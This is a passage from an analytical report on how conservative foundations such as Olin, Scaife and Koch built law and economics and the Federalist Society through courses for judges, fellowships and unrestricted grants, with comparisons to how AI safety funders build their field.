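Other spending achieved less than Olin's staff believed. In a 2000 memo, the foundation celebrated the fellowships at Yale and counted 61 former Olin fellows who were professors at American law schools. One former Yale fellow, writing in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Influence of the Olin Programs in Law and Economics*, was surprised to learn of this. Yale based financial aid only on need, so Olin's money replaced aid the students would have received anyway. The only other benefit he remembered was a yearly invitation to a reception at a professor's house. He thought Olin's support for faculty and summer research did more.

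From 1985 onwards, at least one Olin fellow became a Supreme Court clerk almost every year. Admirers of the programme also cite this record, but it is open to the same doubt, because students good enough to win those clerkships might well have won them without Olin.

### A course for sitting judges

In 1976 Manne invited every federal judge to study economics at a resort in Key Largo, Florida, with all expenses paid. He did not know any of them, and he later called the idea "the nerviest thing imaginable" (Connecticut Public, 2022). He hoped for 25 judges and got 19. Their teachers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, Nobel laureates with very different politics.

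The first course lasted two and a half weeks, because Manne thought that two or three days of economics would do more harm than good. He told the instructors to sit at different tables during meals so they could steer the conversation towards economics. In 1977 he cut the course to two weeks, and from then until the late 1980s more judges applied than he could take. By 1990 about 40 percent of sitting federal judges had attended. Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas both completed the course.

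Manne insisted that he taught economics as a science and left the legal implications to the judges. The programme was less politically balanced than its list of lecturers suggests. George Priest, a Yale professor who taught on it, wrote that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". Samuelson used to tell the judges that he was there to provide political balance, and then lectured on investment and free trade.

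Even so, judges on the left found the course useful. Robert Carter, a New York judge who called himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy". He also wrote to Butler that they had taught him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain, which he had never thought through before.

Corporations gave heavily to Manne's centre. In January 1980 the Washington Post counted 105 corporate contributors, including Exxon, Ford, IBM and Pfizer. The Intercept's *Corporate-Funded Judicial Boot Camp Made Sitting Federal Judges More Conservative* (2018) points out that companies like these regularly had cases before the judges who attended. Manne recalled appealing to eleven large companies by stressing antitrust law, which limits monopolies and price-fixing, and said that each gave $10,000.

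Later in 1980, the federal judiciary's ethics committee decided that judges could attend such seminars for free if they disclosed the value, but not if the sponsor was involved, or likely to be involved, in litigation related to the topics taught. Manne promised the committee's chairman that foundations without corporate ties would pay all the direct costs of the judges' courses. Corporate gifts would go to the centre's overheads and other work, such as the courses for professors. After 1980, companies therefore no longer paid for the judges' hotel rooms, but they still helped fund the centre that ran the courses.

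Olin was one of the funders, but Scaife, which had given the centre about $3 million by 1981, may have given more in the early years. Butler gives no sums for individual donors, so we can't say how much of the course's results to credit to Olin.

The Koch money came later. George Mason was still holding an economics institute for judges in March 2012, according to U.S. Courts' *Report of Privately Funded Seminars* (2015). The Center for Public Integrity found that the Koch foundation and the Searle Freedom Trust sponsored most of the judges' conferences that George Mason and Northwestern University organised between July 2008 and 2012.

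### Measuring the course's effect on rulings

*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026), published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in February, estimates how the course changed judges' decisions. It covers the original programme, which ran from 1976 to 1999. The effect sizes below come from the article's 2024 manuscript.

Federal district judges hold trials and sentence criminals. Circuit judges hear appeals in panels of three, and the Supreme Court reviews fewer than one percent of their decisions. Ash and colleagues matched the attendance records to about 200,000 circuit decisions from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003.

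Judges who chose to study economics may have differed from those who didn't, so the main analysis leaves out judges who never attended. It follows each judge before and after the course and compares the change with colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. In simplified form, the equation is:

*outcome = judge's own average + average for that court and year + γ × (1 after the course, 0 before) + error*

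The number γ is the effect of the course. Suppose one judge attended in 1978 and a colleague in 1983. If the first judge starts voting against regulators more often after 1978 and the colleague does not, the course is a likely cause. Courts mostly assign cases at random, so the two judges should hear similar ones.

This works only if the timing of attendance had little to do with changes in a judge's opinions. Manne's admissions policy supports that assumption, because he invited all federal judges and took them in the order they applied, moving late applicants to a later session in the busiest years. Among the judges who attended, the appointing president's party did not predict the year of attendance, although older judges tended to go earlier.

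| Outcome | Change after the course | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language in circuit opinions | Up 0.36 standard deviations | Stronger before 1987; fades in the long run |
| Circuit votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16 to 17 percentage points | Lasts, but judges may already have been moving that way |
| Conservative circuit votes in economic cases | Up 30 points within six years | Only 800 observations; up 5 points over all years, which could be chance |
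| Prison for convicted defendants | Up 6 points | Moderate; no clear effect for drug crimes |
| Length of prison sentences | Up about 20 percent | Borderline, and sensitive to the method |

The result on regulatory agencies matters most for policy, but its margin of error is wide. The short-run estimate is compatible with an increase of anywhere from about 3 to 29 points. The judges also seem to have been drifting towards voting against the agencies in the three years before they attended. That drift disappears under several alternative methods, but Ash and colleagues say they can't rule out that some judges signed up because their views were already changing. The effect holds when each judge is weighted equally in each year, but not when each case is weighted equally.

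One such ruling, from 1993, concerned an Environmental Protection Agency plan to have companies pay for a new water supply after groundwater contamination. Judge E. Grady Jolly, who had taken Manne's course, rejected the plan as "arbitrary and capricious" and objected to the agency's unrestrained spending. Courts have cited the decision more than 200 times.

The weaker effect for drug crimes fits what the judges heard in class, since Friedman used his lectures to argue for legalising drugs.

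Earlier drafts claimed more. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017) wrote that the training predicted decisions better than a judge's political party. A 2018 draft, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Law and Economics* (2018), credited the course with 28 to 42 percent of the rise in judicial conservatism. Naidu told The Intercept that the ideas spread "like a virus", and the draft reported that untrained judges picked up economic language from trained colleagues. The abstract of Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022) also reported more conservative decisions in economic cases generally and weaker antitrust enforcement.

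None of these claims appears in the published abstract. The manuscript keeps the result on conservative votes, with a warning about the small sample. It describes the antitrust results as mixed and finds little evidence that ideas spread between colleagues. It also cuts the course's share of the rise in judicial conservatism to 10 percent, and even that figure is uncertain because it is calculated from the 5-point effect that could be due to chance. The estimate for votes against the agencies, however, rose from about 5 points in the 2018 draft to 16 or 17. Because the estimates changed so much between versions, their direction is more trustworthy than their exact size.

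The study is good evidence that a short course can, within a year or two, change how powerful officials decide real cases. It doesn't examine Olin's university centres, so it can't show that they changed any rulings. Cao (2020) comes closer in *Quantifying Economic Reasoning in Court*, finding that attendance at law schools with many law and economics professors helps to explain which district judges use more economic reasoning. But students choose their law schools, and Chicago had such professors long before Olin paid for any.

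Applications to Manne's course fell from the late 1980s, and Butler thinks the main reason may be that newer judges had already encountered the subject at law school. If so, the professors were reaching future judges, though nobody has measured how this affected their rulings.

### Why the field grew, and how AI compares

Manne's method doesn't explain the field's growth by itself. In 2008 the Kauffman Foundation, which promotes entrepreneurship, funded a new programme of legal research at Yale, Harvard, Stanford and other universities. The programme's organiser named Manne as his model, according to Fortune (2008), but it produced nothing on the scale of law and economics. Gindis and Medema argue in *Henry Manne, Pareto in the Pines* that Manne also depended on law schools' demand for social science at the time and on the failure of a rival movement.

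Early law and economics scholars had easy questions to answer. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, remembered "an open field begging for people to do great work". He joked that he got tenure for pointing out, in bankruptcy law, that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Some of his articles went from idea to acceptance by a leading law review in four days. Young scholars could build a career quickly, and the research required little more than their time.

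AI law is in a similar position. Courts have settled little about who should pay when an AI system causes harm, and a law professor needs no expensive equipment to work on the question. The Law & Economics Center's *Henry G. Manne Program in Law & Economics 2025* lists a paper on insuring AI risk by Gabriel Weil, a law professor who is also a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI. The paper concerns companies that are too little deterred by the threat of a lawsuit because they could cause more damage than they could pay for. Scholars in the established field are also taking up AI for their own reasons. The 2026 meeting of the American Law and Economics Association included a paper on price discrimination by large language models, a consumer problem far removed from catastrophic risk.

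Technical AI safety has at least as many open questions, but they cost more to answer because the research needs computing power, and the companies that own the most advanced models decide who may study them.

A new field also needs the respect of scholars in nearby fields. Open Philanthropy looked at two fields that hardly grew: cryonics, which preserves the dead at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later, and molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build almost anything atom by atom. In both, advocates courted the public before they had done much technical work, and they dismissed the established scientists in nearby fields, who then shut them out. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the comparison, adds that the fields may have hardly grown because their ideas were too implausible.

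Manne avoided both mistakes by teaching standard economics, hiring famous lecturers and going to professors and judges before the public. Ash and colleagues argue that this is why the course worked. Professional norms oblige an economist to report what the analysis shows, so even a judge who distrusts the lecturer's politics has a reason to listen.

AI safety began outside the universities, among people whom many AI researchers did not take seriously, but it has since gained respectable backers. In 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with about $5.6 million over five years from Open Philanthropy. He was the kind of professor Olin looked for, tenured at a leading university and already eager to do the work. Adjusted for inflation, that grant was about three fifths of the recorded spending on law and economics by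 Olin and its allies from 1985 to 1989.

Academic standing probably counts for less in AI than it did in law. Olin's programmes could spread because elite law schools train the professors who teach elsewhere. AI companies hire many of the best young researchers before they teach, so people inside the companies also have to respect a safety idea.

Law and economics was also open to people who disagreed about politics. Guido Calabresi of Yale, one of its pioneers, was a liberal. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, moderate liberals eventually came to dominate the field, and it grew so mathematical that many law professors could not follow it. *Contemporary Law and Economics* (Chilton, Macey and Versteeg, 2026) defines the field by its social-science methods and does not mention free markets. Olin got a respected field partly by accepting that it might move away from Olin's views.

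AI safety funders would have to accept the same risk. AI law may attract scholars of differing politics more easily, because liability and insurance work through incentives and private contracts. That suits free-market scholars at George Mason as well as people who fear a catastrophe and want companies to be more careful.

AI funders could copy Manne's courses for judges and officials faster than the rest of his work. Small efforts already exist. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI started a three-day course for congressional staff in 2022, and the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' education agency, published an introduction to AI for judges in 2023. Both offer much less than Manne's two weeks of classes with assigned reading, and there is no comparable study of their effects.

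A longer course would need an agreed body of knowledge to teach. When judges asked Samuelson what he disagreed with in the other lecturers' teaching, he admitted that they agreed on how markets work but differed over what government should do. AI researchers agree on how models are trained, but they disagree about how dangerous future systems will be, which is a question of fact. A course could present that disagreement fairly, but it might then persuade fewer people than Manne's did.

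AI companies are frequent defendants, so a course on AI liability paid for by one of them would conflict with the ethics committee's 1980 rule. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is a stake in OpenAI, would face much the same objection. Independent foundations are better placed to fund such a course, if they can show that their money doesn't come from a company with a case before the judges.

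## Finding people and connecting them

Henry Manne taught people who already had influence. The foundations also looked for people without influence yet, most of them students and young lawyers, and paid for them to meet one another or to compete for a first academic job. At that stage there was often no project to judge, so the donors had to decide based on the person.

### The Federalist Society

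Three law students, Steven Calabresi at Yale and Lee Liberman Otis and David McIntosh at Chicago, founded the Federalist Society in 1982 for conservatives and libertarians who felt outnumbered at leading law schools. They already had a plan but needed money, and *The John M. Olin Fellowships and the Advancement of Conservatism* (Cady, 2016) describes how they got it. Their friend Spencer Abraham, who edited a conservative law journal at Harvard and knew Irving Kristol's son, used his contacts to reach Michael Joyce at the Olin Foundation. Joyce saw a chance to gain a presence at several top law schools at once.

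Olin gave the journal $6,000 and helped about seventy students travel to the Society's first conference, at Yale in April 1982. Robert Bork and Antonin Scalia spoke there. Stephen Breyer, later a liberal Supreme Court justice, agreed to speak but had to cancel.

By October 1983 the Society had raised $103,000, more than half of it from Olin and the small grantmaker that Kristol and William Simon had set up. Over two decades Olin gave the Society more than $5.5 million, about 1.5 percent of the foundation's total spending and less than a tenth of what it spent on law and economics. Eugene Meyer, who ran the Society for more than forty years, has said that it might not exist without Olin. The Society clearly depended on Olin at the start, though grantees tend to give their donors generous credit.

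*Understanding Federalist Society Network Influence* (Hollis-Brusky, 2015) put the network at more than 40,000 people, about 10,000 of them students and the rest mostly practising lawyers. The number of students has hardly changed since, with University of Maryland's *The Federalist Society* giving more than 10,000, at all 204 accredited law schools. But the lawyers' division has roughly doubled, to more than 60,000, according to Ballotpedia's *The Federalist Society*, so most of the recent growth has come from people who had already left law school. The Federalist Society's *2024 Annual Report* lists 1,374 student speaker events in a year, with more than 74,000 attendees.

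Steven Teles, whom Open Philanthropy quotes, identifies four things the Society does for the conservative legal movement. It recruits students and lawyers. It trains them through frequent debates, which teach them the arguments and make them more confident, and by having them run chapters, which teaches them to lead. It makes conservative legal ideas respectable. It also creates networks of people who know and trust one another.

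Respectability matters more in law than in most of politics because judges, unlike legislators, have to publish reasons that other lawyers will accept. As Hollis-Brusky explains, a judge who wants to abandon an established doctrine needs arguments that the profession already takes seriously, and the Society's scholars and lawyers spend years developing them.

Its meetings also bring together people who would otherwise rarely meet, such as students and their potential employers. Hollis-Brusky classified the speakers at its national meetings from 1982 to 2011 and found that 37 percent were academics, 13 percent federal judges and 10 percent officials of the executive branch.

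### Networks as a by-product

Teles thinks the networks may be the most important thing the Society produces, yet he insists they were by-products. Students came because they enjoyed the debates, and the friendships they made later helped Republican administrations find lawyers for government jobs and judgeships. He warns that people who try to copy the Society often try to build a network directly, and he thinks the Society succeeded because it didn't pursue one that way.

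This is plausibly because a club whose purpose was to place allies in office would mostly attract people who wanted a job, and few liberal professors would agree to debate there. Its events would become duller and less prestigious, so ambitious students would have less reason to come. The Society has been careful to avoid being seen as such a club. It doesn't lobby, endorse candidates or bring lawsuits, although its members do all three. In a 2018 interview that PJ Media (2018) quotes, Teles said that its staff spend the overwhelming majority of their hours on debates and speakers.

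The founders wanted a network from the beginning, though. Calabresi told Hollis-Brusky that his goal was to "create a network of alumni who have been shaped in a particular way". The founders got one by organising events that people would have attended anyway.

In *Four Theses on the Conservative Legal Movement*, the political scientist Henry Farrell gives less credit to the debates and argues that the Society thrives because it controls access to jobs. Judges choose their own clerks, so a young lawyer who wants to work for a conservative judge or a Republican administration has good reason to be active in the Society. Membership also helps the people hiring, because few people would fake conservative views through years of evening meetings, while anyone can do so in an interview. Farrell's main evidence is the American Constitution Society, the liberal equivalent, which also holds debates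 but has no comparable control over clerkships and is much weaker.

Each account is probably right about a different period. In 1982 the Society had no record of getting anyone a job, so the debates and the company must have drawn the first members. By the time President Trump was advertising his lists of Society-approved judges, it had become the "de facto gatekeeper" for conservative lawyers seeking judgeships, in the words of an interview published by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. Like the Society in 1982, a funder starting a network today has no jobs to hand out, so Teles's advice is more useful than Farrell's for the first decade.

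Conservative lawyers disagree about how well the Society unites the movement, according to *Lawyer Networks*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy that draws on its author's interviews with them for a book. They suggested that the Society and the Heritage Foundation reached more deeply into some parts of the coalition than others.

### Fellowships for future law professors

By the mid-1990s Olin had helped many free-market scholars into law schools, but mostly as specialists in law and economics. James Piereson also wanted more conservatives in constitutional law, and he expected any dean to reject an open proposal to fund them. In 1996 he asked Meyer how to change the ideological balance of the law schools.

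Meyer knew that candidates for law teaching jobs needed one or two published articles, which practising lawyers rarely have time to write. Universities had fellowships for this purpose, but he thought the senior professors who controlled them favoured the left. So from 1997 Olin funded separate fellowships, run by the Federalist Society. Fellows spend a year writing at a good law school, with no teaching duties. By 2016 the stipend was $60,000 plus health insurance. The programme also paid the host school, on the understanding that it would include the fellow in its lunches and workshops.

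Cady followed the careers of all fifty fellows from 1997 to 2011. Excluding two who taught abroad, 32 of the other 48 had reached tenured or tenure-track posts at American law schools. Only about 12 percent of applicants in the academic job market as a whole succeeded between 1991 and 2007. If every fellow had received $60,000, the stipends would have totaled $3 million, or a little under $100,000 for each of the 32 professors.

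But the fellows were not typical applicants. Thirty-four of the fifty had degrees from five law schools that train a large share of law professors, and twelve had clerked at the Supreme Court. Teles thought such people would very likely have found teaching jobs anyway. The fellows Cady interviewed gave the programme much of the credit, and one said he would not have become an academic without it. However, they had all received a year's salary from it, and Cady's study appeared in the Harvard journal that Olin had supported in 1982. A better test would compare the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection.

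The programme did less well by its own standards. It was meant to bring conservatives into fields beyond law and economics, but 11 of the 13 law and economics fellows found posts, compared with 21 of the other 35. Six fellows taught at the fourteen highest-ranked law schools (Cady's text says five but names six). Seven taught at George Mason and Notre Dame, where conservatives already felt welcome.

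Olin also wanted its ideas to reach students. Most of the 32 professors taught at least one required first-year course, but the students Cady contacted could rarely tell from the classes that their professor was conservative. One professor without tenure avoided showing it because they feared bad course evaluations.

Counting professors can also miss or undervalue the most influential fellows. Cady's table records Amy Coney Barrett, a fellow in 2001, as one professor at Notre Dame, but she joined the Supreme Court in 2020. It records two fellows without academic posts as failures. Carrie Severino became policy director of a group that campaigns for conservative judges, and President Trump appointed Steven Menashi to a federal appeals court in 2019. All three had clerked at the Supreme Court, so the fellowship may have made little difference to their careers.

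Finding evidence of influence requires tracing ideas as well as people. Hollis-Brusky's *It's the Network* (2013) does this for twelve Supreme Court cases on federalism and the separation of powers, decided between 1983 and 2001. Federalist Society members took part in these cases as litigators, scholars, judges and amicus brief writers, and she looked for their arguments in the Court's opinions. Their ideas spread furthest in the cases where the Court departed most from its earlier doctrine. That is much better evidence than a list of members' jobs, although a justice who had already decided how to vote could have borrowed the arguments afterwards.

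The Koch network started with younger people and supported many more of them. The economist F. A. Harper founded the Institute for Humane Studies in 1961, and Charles Koch backed it and helped lead it for decades. It runs seminars on classical liberal ideas for students and gives modest grants to graduate students seeking academic careers in economics, philosophy and history as well as law. This approach fits Koch's 1978 complaint that a shortage of talented people had held back his giving, but it also makes the results harder to trace. Cady could look up fifty careers one by one, but a student who attends a week-long seminar at twenty and becomes a professor at thirty-five has many other influences in between.

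### Courses and fellowships in AI safety

AI safety funders have built a similar pipeline much faster. BlueDot Impact runs online courses that introduce people to the field. Coefficient Giving reported in October 2025 that more than 4,500 people had taken them, and that some now worked at the United Nations, the UK's AI institute and major AI companies. In the same post, it also described the 4,500 as people who enrolled, so fewer may have finished, and the jobs a few students got are weak evidence about the typical student.

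University AI safety groups are the closest equivalent of the Federalist Society's chapters. In July 2025, Open Philanthropy handed over its funding of these groups to Kairos, an organisation that supports them. Kairos announced in September 2026 that it had raised $50 million to develop talent for the field, according to *Building the field of AI safety*, an index of posts on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. That is nine times what Olin gave the Federalist Society over two decades, or about four times after adjusting for inflation.

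The mentoring programme MATS takes people who are closer to a job. Its autumn 2026 programme lasted ten weeks. MATS offers each fellow in its next cohort a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing power, as well as housing, food and travel. A cohort has about 120 fellows, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the programme's alumni survey. In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year, as announced in *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. At those rates the stipends and computing alone cost about $5 million a cohort, or more than $15 million a year. The three cohorts take in about 360 people, seven times as many as the law professor fellowships supported in their first fifteen years.

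MATS says that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, down from the 80 percent it reported in 2025. The fall may reflect a different definition, or recent fellows who are still looking for work. Thomas-Walters (2026) notes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that such discrepancies are common. A programme's placement rate can differ between its own web pages, probably because staff update some and not others.

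The alumni survey gives more detail, but only 123 people answered, and those who had done well were more likely to reply. The analysts warn that alumni who credit MATS with their careers are giving an opinion. Cady's interviews have the same weakness.

Nobody has worked out how many of these people would have entered the field without a fellowship. Thomas-Walters reports that Chris Clay, who assembled more than 600 alumni profiles from nine programmes, asked for someone to study this in January 2024. By September 2026 she knew of no one who had. MATS may now be able to, because in summer 2026 it reviewed all applications centrally for the first time. Before that, each research stream chose its own fellows. If MATS ranks applicants on a single scale, it could compare the careers of people just above and just below the cut-off a few years later.

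Even a good answer would measure only placement. A researcher who joins an AI company's safety team counts as a success even if their work never changes any of the company's decisions. MATS also reports more than 215 publications and 17,000 citations, which come closer to measuring influence, but only among other researchers.

*AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* (Clay, 2025) argues that the pipeline mostly produces researchers, which leaves too few people who can run organisations or do advocacy. It adds that organisations needing such people tend to hire former researchers instead. The Federalist Society trains its chapter presidents at an annual conference, and each year hundreds of them practise raising interest, inviting speakers and managing volunteers. AI safety's student groups could do the same if their funders valued good organisers as much as future researchers.

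Teles would probably also point out that AI safety programmes advertise their placement rates, while the Federalist Society advertises its debates. Placement rates help good applicants choose between programmes, and MATS fellows have other reasons to come, since they do real research. But if jobs become the main attraction, funders will find it harder to tell who cares about AI safety. Teles also advises against copying the Society's structure, because it met a particular need of conservatives at liberal law schools.

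For some purposes, an AI funder may not need a new network. The Federalist Society held its first conference on AI in 2024. Someone who wants conservative lawyers to think about AI risk could offer speakers for its events.

### Paying for staff in Congress

Some AI safety money pays for people to work inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022 with Open Philanthropy's support, pays technologists and places them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, usually for a year or two.

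In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working in offices helping to write AI legislation. Critics said this gave a single donor's network too much influence in Congress, and that the network's concern with catastrophic risks would distract lawmakers from harms AI was already causing. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to leading AI companies, which strict licensing rules might protect from smaller competitors.

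Horizon replied that it was independent and non-partisan, that it did not choose fellows for their views on AI risk, and that the host offices decided what the fellows worked on. Outside funding for congressional staff was not new, since the American Association for the Advancement of Science has run fellowships for scientists in Congress since 1973.

Politico showed that the fellows had access but didn't show that they had changed the text of a bill. Still, funders who cite placements in government as a success when they raise money can't consistently dismiss the same placements as unimportant when critics object.

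The Federalist Society has faced less of this objection because the government pays the salaries of members who take government jobs. Horizon's fellows depend on a donor for their income while they work for a legislator, so the donor's identity matters more. Having several unrelated donors would weaken the criticism.

### A shortage of grantmakers

Funders also have to find people to choose the grantees. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for jobs on its AI teams because too few people had applied. It expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. The entire Olin Foundation spent roughly $46 million a year in today's money at its peak. Coefficient Giving said it often hired fewer people than it had planned, and that each unfilled post usually left millions of dollars unspent for another year.

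One person who had made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund disagreed. He pointed out that the Fund hires people for a month or two to give away millions, largely on common-sense judgments about which groups seem good and short of money. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the Fund should stop if it doesn't. He named five organisations that he thought could make good use of another $10 million.

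Coefficient Giving answered that a good organisation can have a funding gap because it wants other donors, has recently received a grant, or has a next project that is less valuable than the alternatives. But some organisations were waiting because no one had time to look at them. This supports both the claim that there are too few people to evaluate grants and the claim that some money could move faster with less scrutiny.

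They also disagreed about who could apply. A Coefficient Giving employee had earlier said that grantmakers needed about six years' experience. The organisation now said that it often hired generalists straight from university, and a reader replied that its examples had all studied at Harvard or Oxford. The head of an advocacy group had earlier looked up the staff of five AI safety funders and found nobody who had made grants at a conventional foundation. That suggests AI safety funders could also recruit from conventional foundations, although Piereson came to Olin from academia and learned on the job.

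Much of the shortage of grantmakers comes from the kind of work Coefficient Giving wants to do. It increasingly decides what the field lacks, looks for a founder and helps to start the organisation, which takes far more staff time per dollar than responding to applications, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly does. It closed a call for proposals to make room for this work. Kristol's approach of backing people who already have a plan needs fewer grantmakers, but it works only if the right people come forward in time. Coefficient Giving says it has not received good applications for many of the gaps it sees, and with short AI timelines it does not want to wait for them.

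## Setting the length and conditions of grants

After choosing a recipient, a funder has to decide how long the money will last and what the recipient may spend it on. Many writers on philanthropy think the conservative foundations gave unusually long grants with unusually few restrictions. Levere repeated this claim in *Why far-right philanthropy keeps winning* (2026) and added that groups defending democracy are nearly 30 percent less likely than their opponents to receive flexible money. She cites no study for that figure, however, and she runs an organisation that promotes flexible funding. The older evidence is better, but it supports only part of the claim about the conservative foundations.

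### How much of the money was unrestricted

The usual source on these grants is *Moving a Public Policy Agenda* (1997), by the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, a liberal watchdog that wanted other foundations to learn from the right. The report examined the 1992 to 1994 grants of twelve conservative foundations, including Olin, two Scaife foundations and three Koch family foundations.

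The twelve foundations awarded $300 million in those three years. The committee classed $210 million of that, about 2,400 grants, as support for conservative policy. General operating support made up 36 percent of the $210 million, compared with 18 percent for all American foundations in 1994. Without the academic grants, which usually paid for a particular programme, general operating support rises to 48 percent of the conservative total.

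*Axis of Ideology* (Krehely, House and Kernan, 2004) repeated the exercise for the same committee with a larger sample of 79 foundations, which gave $254 million to 331 organisations from 1999 to 2001. At least 37 percent of that money was general operating support, compared with 13.6 percent for foundations as a whole. The true share was probably higher, because the foundations stated no purpose for $69.7 million of their grants. General operating support made up 51 percent of the grants with a stated purpose.

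| Type of recipient | Unrestricted share, 1992–94 | Unrestricted share, 1999–2001 (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and academic programmes | 19% | 22% |
| Think tanks and policy groups | 44% | 31% |
| Legal organisations | 62% | 47% |
| Media | 60% | 34% |
| Defence and foreign affairs | 50% | 33% |
| All recipients | 36% | 37% |

The two columns don't show a trend, since the samples and categories differ. But both studies found that universities received much less freedom than legal groups did. The foundations gave flexible money to organisations that already shared their aims, and restricted it to particular purposes at organisations where many of the people in charge didn't share them.

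The comparison with other foundations probably overstates how much less the conservative foundations restricted their grants. The conservative figures cover only policy work, while the figures for all foundations cover every kind of grant, including hospital buildings and museum collections, which donors of any politics would restrict. A fairer analysis would compare what conservative and liberal donors gave to the same kind of organisation.

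Rich's *War of Ideas* (2005) comes closer to doing that. It compares twelve conservative foundations with twelve progressive ones in 2002 and finds that the progressive foundations gave more to policy institutes, $38.0 million against $29.4 million. But the conservative foundations had far smaller assets and gave policy institutes 1.7 percent of them, about five times the progressive share.

Rich gives figures on grant restrictions for only one pair of foundations. In 2000 the conservative Bradley Foundation gave policy institutes $6.5 million, about $3.8 million (58 percent) of it as general operating support. The Mott Foundation, which he describes as generally progressive, gave them nearly $7.5 million, but only $460,000 (6 percent) of it was general operating support. One pair can't represent all donors, and neither foundation is Olin, Scaife or Koch. But James Piereson of Olin told Rich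 much the same thing in 1999, complaining that liberal foundations "support projects but not institutions".

None of the three studies measured how long grants lasted. The National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy bases its claim about long-term funding on how long the foundations had supported similar work, which for many of them was up to two decades. A donor can do that with a single twenty-year commitment or with twenty separate annual gifts, but annual gifts leave the recipient much less secure. The conservative foundations mostly chose something closer to annual gifts.

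### Scaife and the Heritage Foundation

Richard Mellon Scaife's gifts to the Heritage Foundation are the best-documented example. Kaiser and Chinoy (1999), Washington Post reporters who compiled a database of nearly all his giving, found that he first contributed in 1974, a year after Heritage opened. The brewer Joseph Coors had given the first $250,000 and got most of the public credit, but within two years Scaife had given more than twice that amount.

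| Year | Scaife's gift | Heritage's income or budget | Scaife's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | $420,000 | $1.0 million | 42% |
| About 1981 | Nearly $900,000 | $5.3 million | 17% |
| 1998 | $1.3 million | $43 million | 3% |

The middle row comes from Rothmyer and the other two from Kaiser and Chinoy, who put the total by 1998 at more than $23 million. Edwin Feulner, Heritage's president, called the early support "absolutely critical". Scaife made most of his grants without conditions.

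The gifts have continued since his death. The Sarah Scaife Foundation gave Heritage $1.3 million in 2020, according to InfluenceWatch. Kindora's grantmaker profile, *Sarah Scaife Foundation Incorporated*, lists $1 million in 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025, both for general operations. Scaife money has now supported Heritage for more than fifty years, though the 1976 gift was worth about twice the 2025 one after adjusting for inflation.

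Heritage used those years to find other donors. FreedomWorks' *Conservative Crusaders*, an article from the early 2000s, reports that since the mid-1980s Heritage had received more than $12.5 million from Bradley and $7.6 million from Olin. By 1996, foundations together supplied only about a fifth of its budget, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Conservative think tanks gain influence and reshape social issues debate report says*. At some other conservative institutes, grants made up as much as 70 percent of the budget.

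The Pacific Legal Foundation's history was similar. Scaife supplied at least half of its budget in the early years. Its president was surprised when the reporters told him in 1999 how large Scaife's share had been.

Scaife's advisers, who favoured smaller annual gifts, also warned him against endowing whole universities or hospitals, because government funding would always be larger. He still concentrated his giving, and by 1998 Heritage, the Hoover Institution, the American Enterprise Institute and the Center for Strategic and International Studies had received roughly $65 million, or 19 percent of his donations to conservative causes.

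Heritage has since received at least one multi-year commitment. Levere reports that in 2023 a family that had supported Heritage for nearly half a century promised it $25 million over five years. A promise like that lets an organisation sign a lease or offer someone a five-year job. Scaife gave annually, so Heritage could make such plans only to the extent that it trusted him to continue.

### What flexible money is good for

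An organisation with unrestricted money can change its work without asking its funders. If Congress drops an environmental bill and takes up Social Security, such a think tank can move its staff to the new subject that week, while one funded by project grants has to finish the environmental study. Rich adds that progressive foundations were organised by issue, so the groups they funded specialised too. Many of these groups did excellent work, but they couldn't follow the legislative agenda as easily as Heritage could.

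Flexible money also pays for things that few donors want to fund, such as accountants, spare office space and the months between projects. Without it, an organisation has to keep inventing projects that donors will like. Long commitments also let the director spend less time raising money. Levere cites a voting-rights group whose funding fell 40 percent between 2020 and 2021. Such a group has to dismiss people after each election and train new ones before the next.

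American tax law gives policy groups a further reason to prefer general support. Foundations can't pay for lobbying (communicating with legislators about particular bills), but the charities they support may do a limited amount. As Krehely and colleagues explain, a charity can spend general operating support on lobbying without risking the foundation's tax status. A foundation can also support a project that includes some lobbying, but its grants can't exceed the part of the budget that pays for other work. If $20,000 of a $100,000 project is for lobbying, the foundation may give at most $80,000.

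### Complacency, dependence and collapse

The same freedom can protect poor work. A group with guaranteed general support may miss what it would have learned from donors refusing to fund particular projects. The early conservative law firms are a plausible example, since Scaife funded all of them while they achieved the modest results that Michael Horowitz criticised in 1980. Kaiser and Chinoy found that many of Scaife's recipients had no lasting effect. They don't say how many would have done better on stricter terms, and a donor who backs new organisations can expect some to fail.

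Other groups depended on their donors more heavily than Heritage did. People For the American Way's *Buying a Movement* (1996), a report by a liberal advocacy group, collected several examples:

- Koch foundations gave the Institute for Justice $700,000 in 1992, equal to 70 percent of its 1993 budget.
- The Koch family supplied $1.75 million of the Cato Institute's $3.2 million budget in 1990, or 55 percent.
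- Four foundations, including Olin and Sarah Scaife, provided more than 60 percent of the Ethics and Public Policy Center's income in 1993.

Heavy dependence on its early donors did not stop the Institute for Justice from becoming one of the movement's most successful law firms. Almost every new organisation begins with one or two donors. Relying on so few becomes dangerous later, if the organisation's budget grows without new donors.

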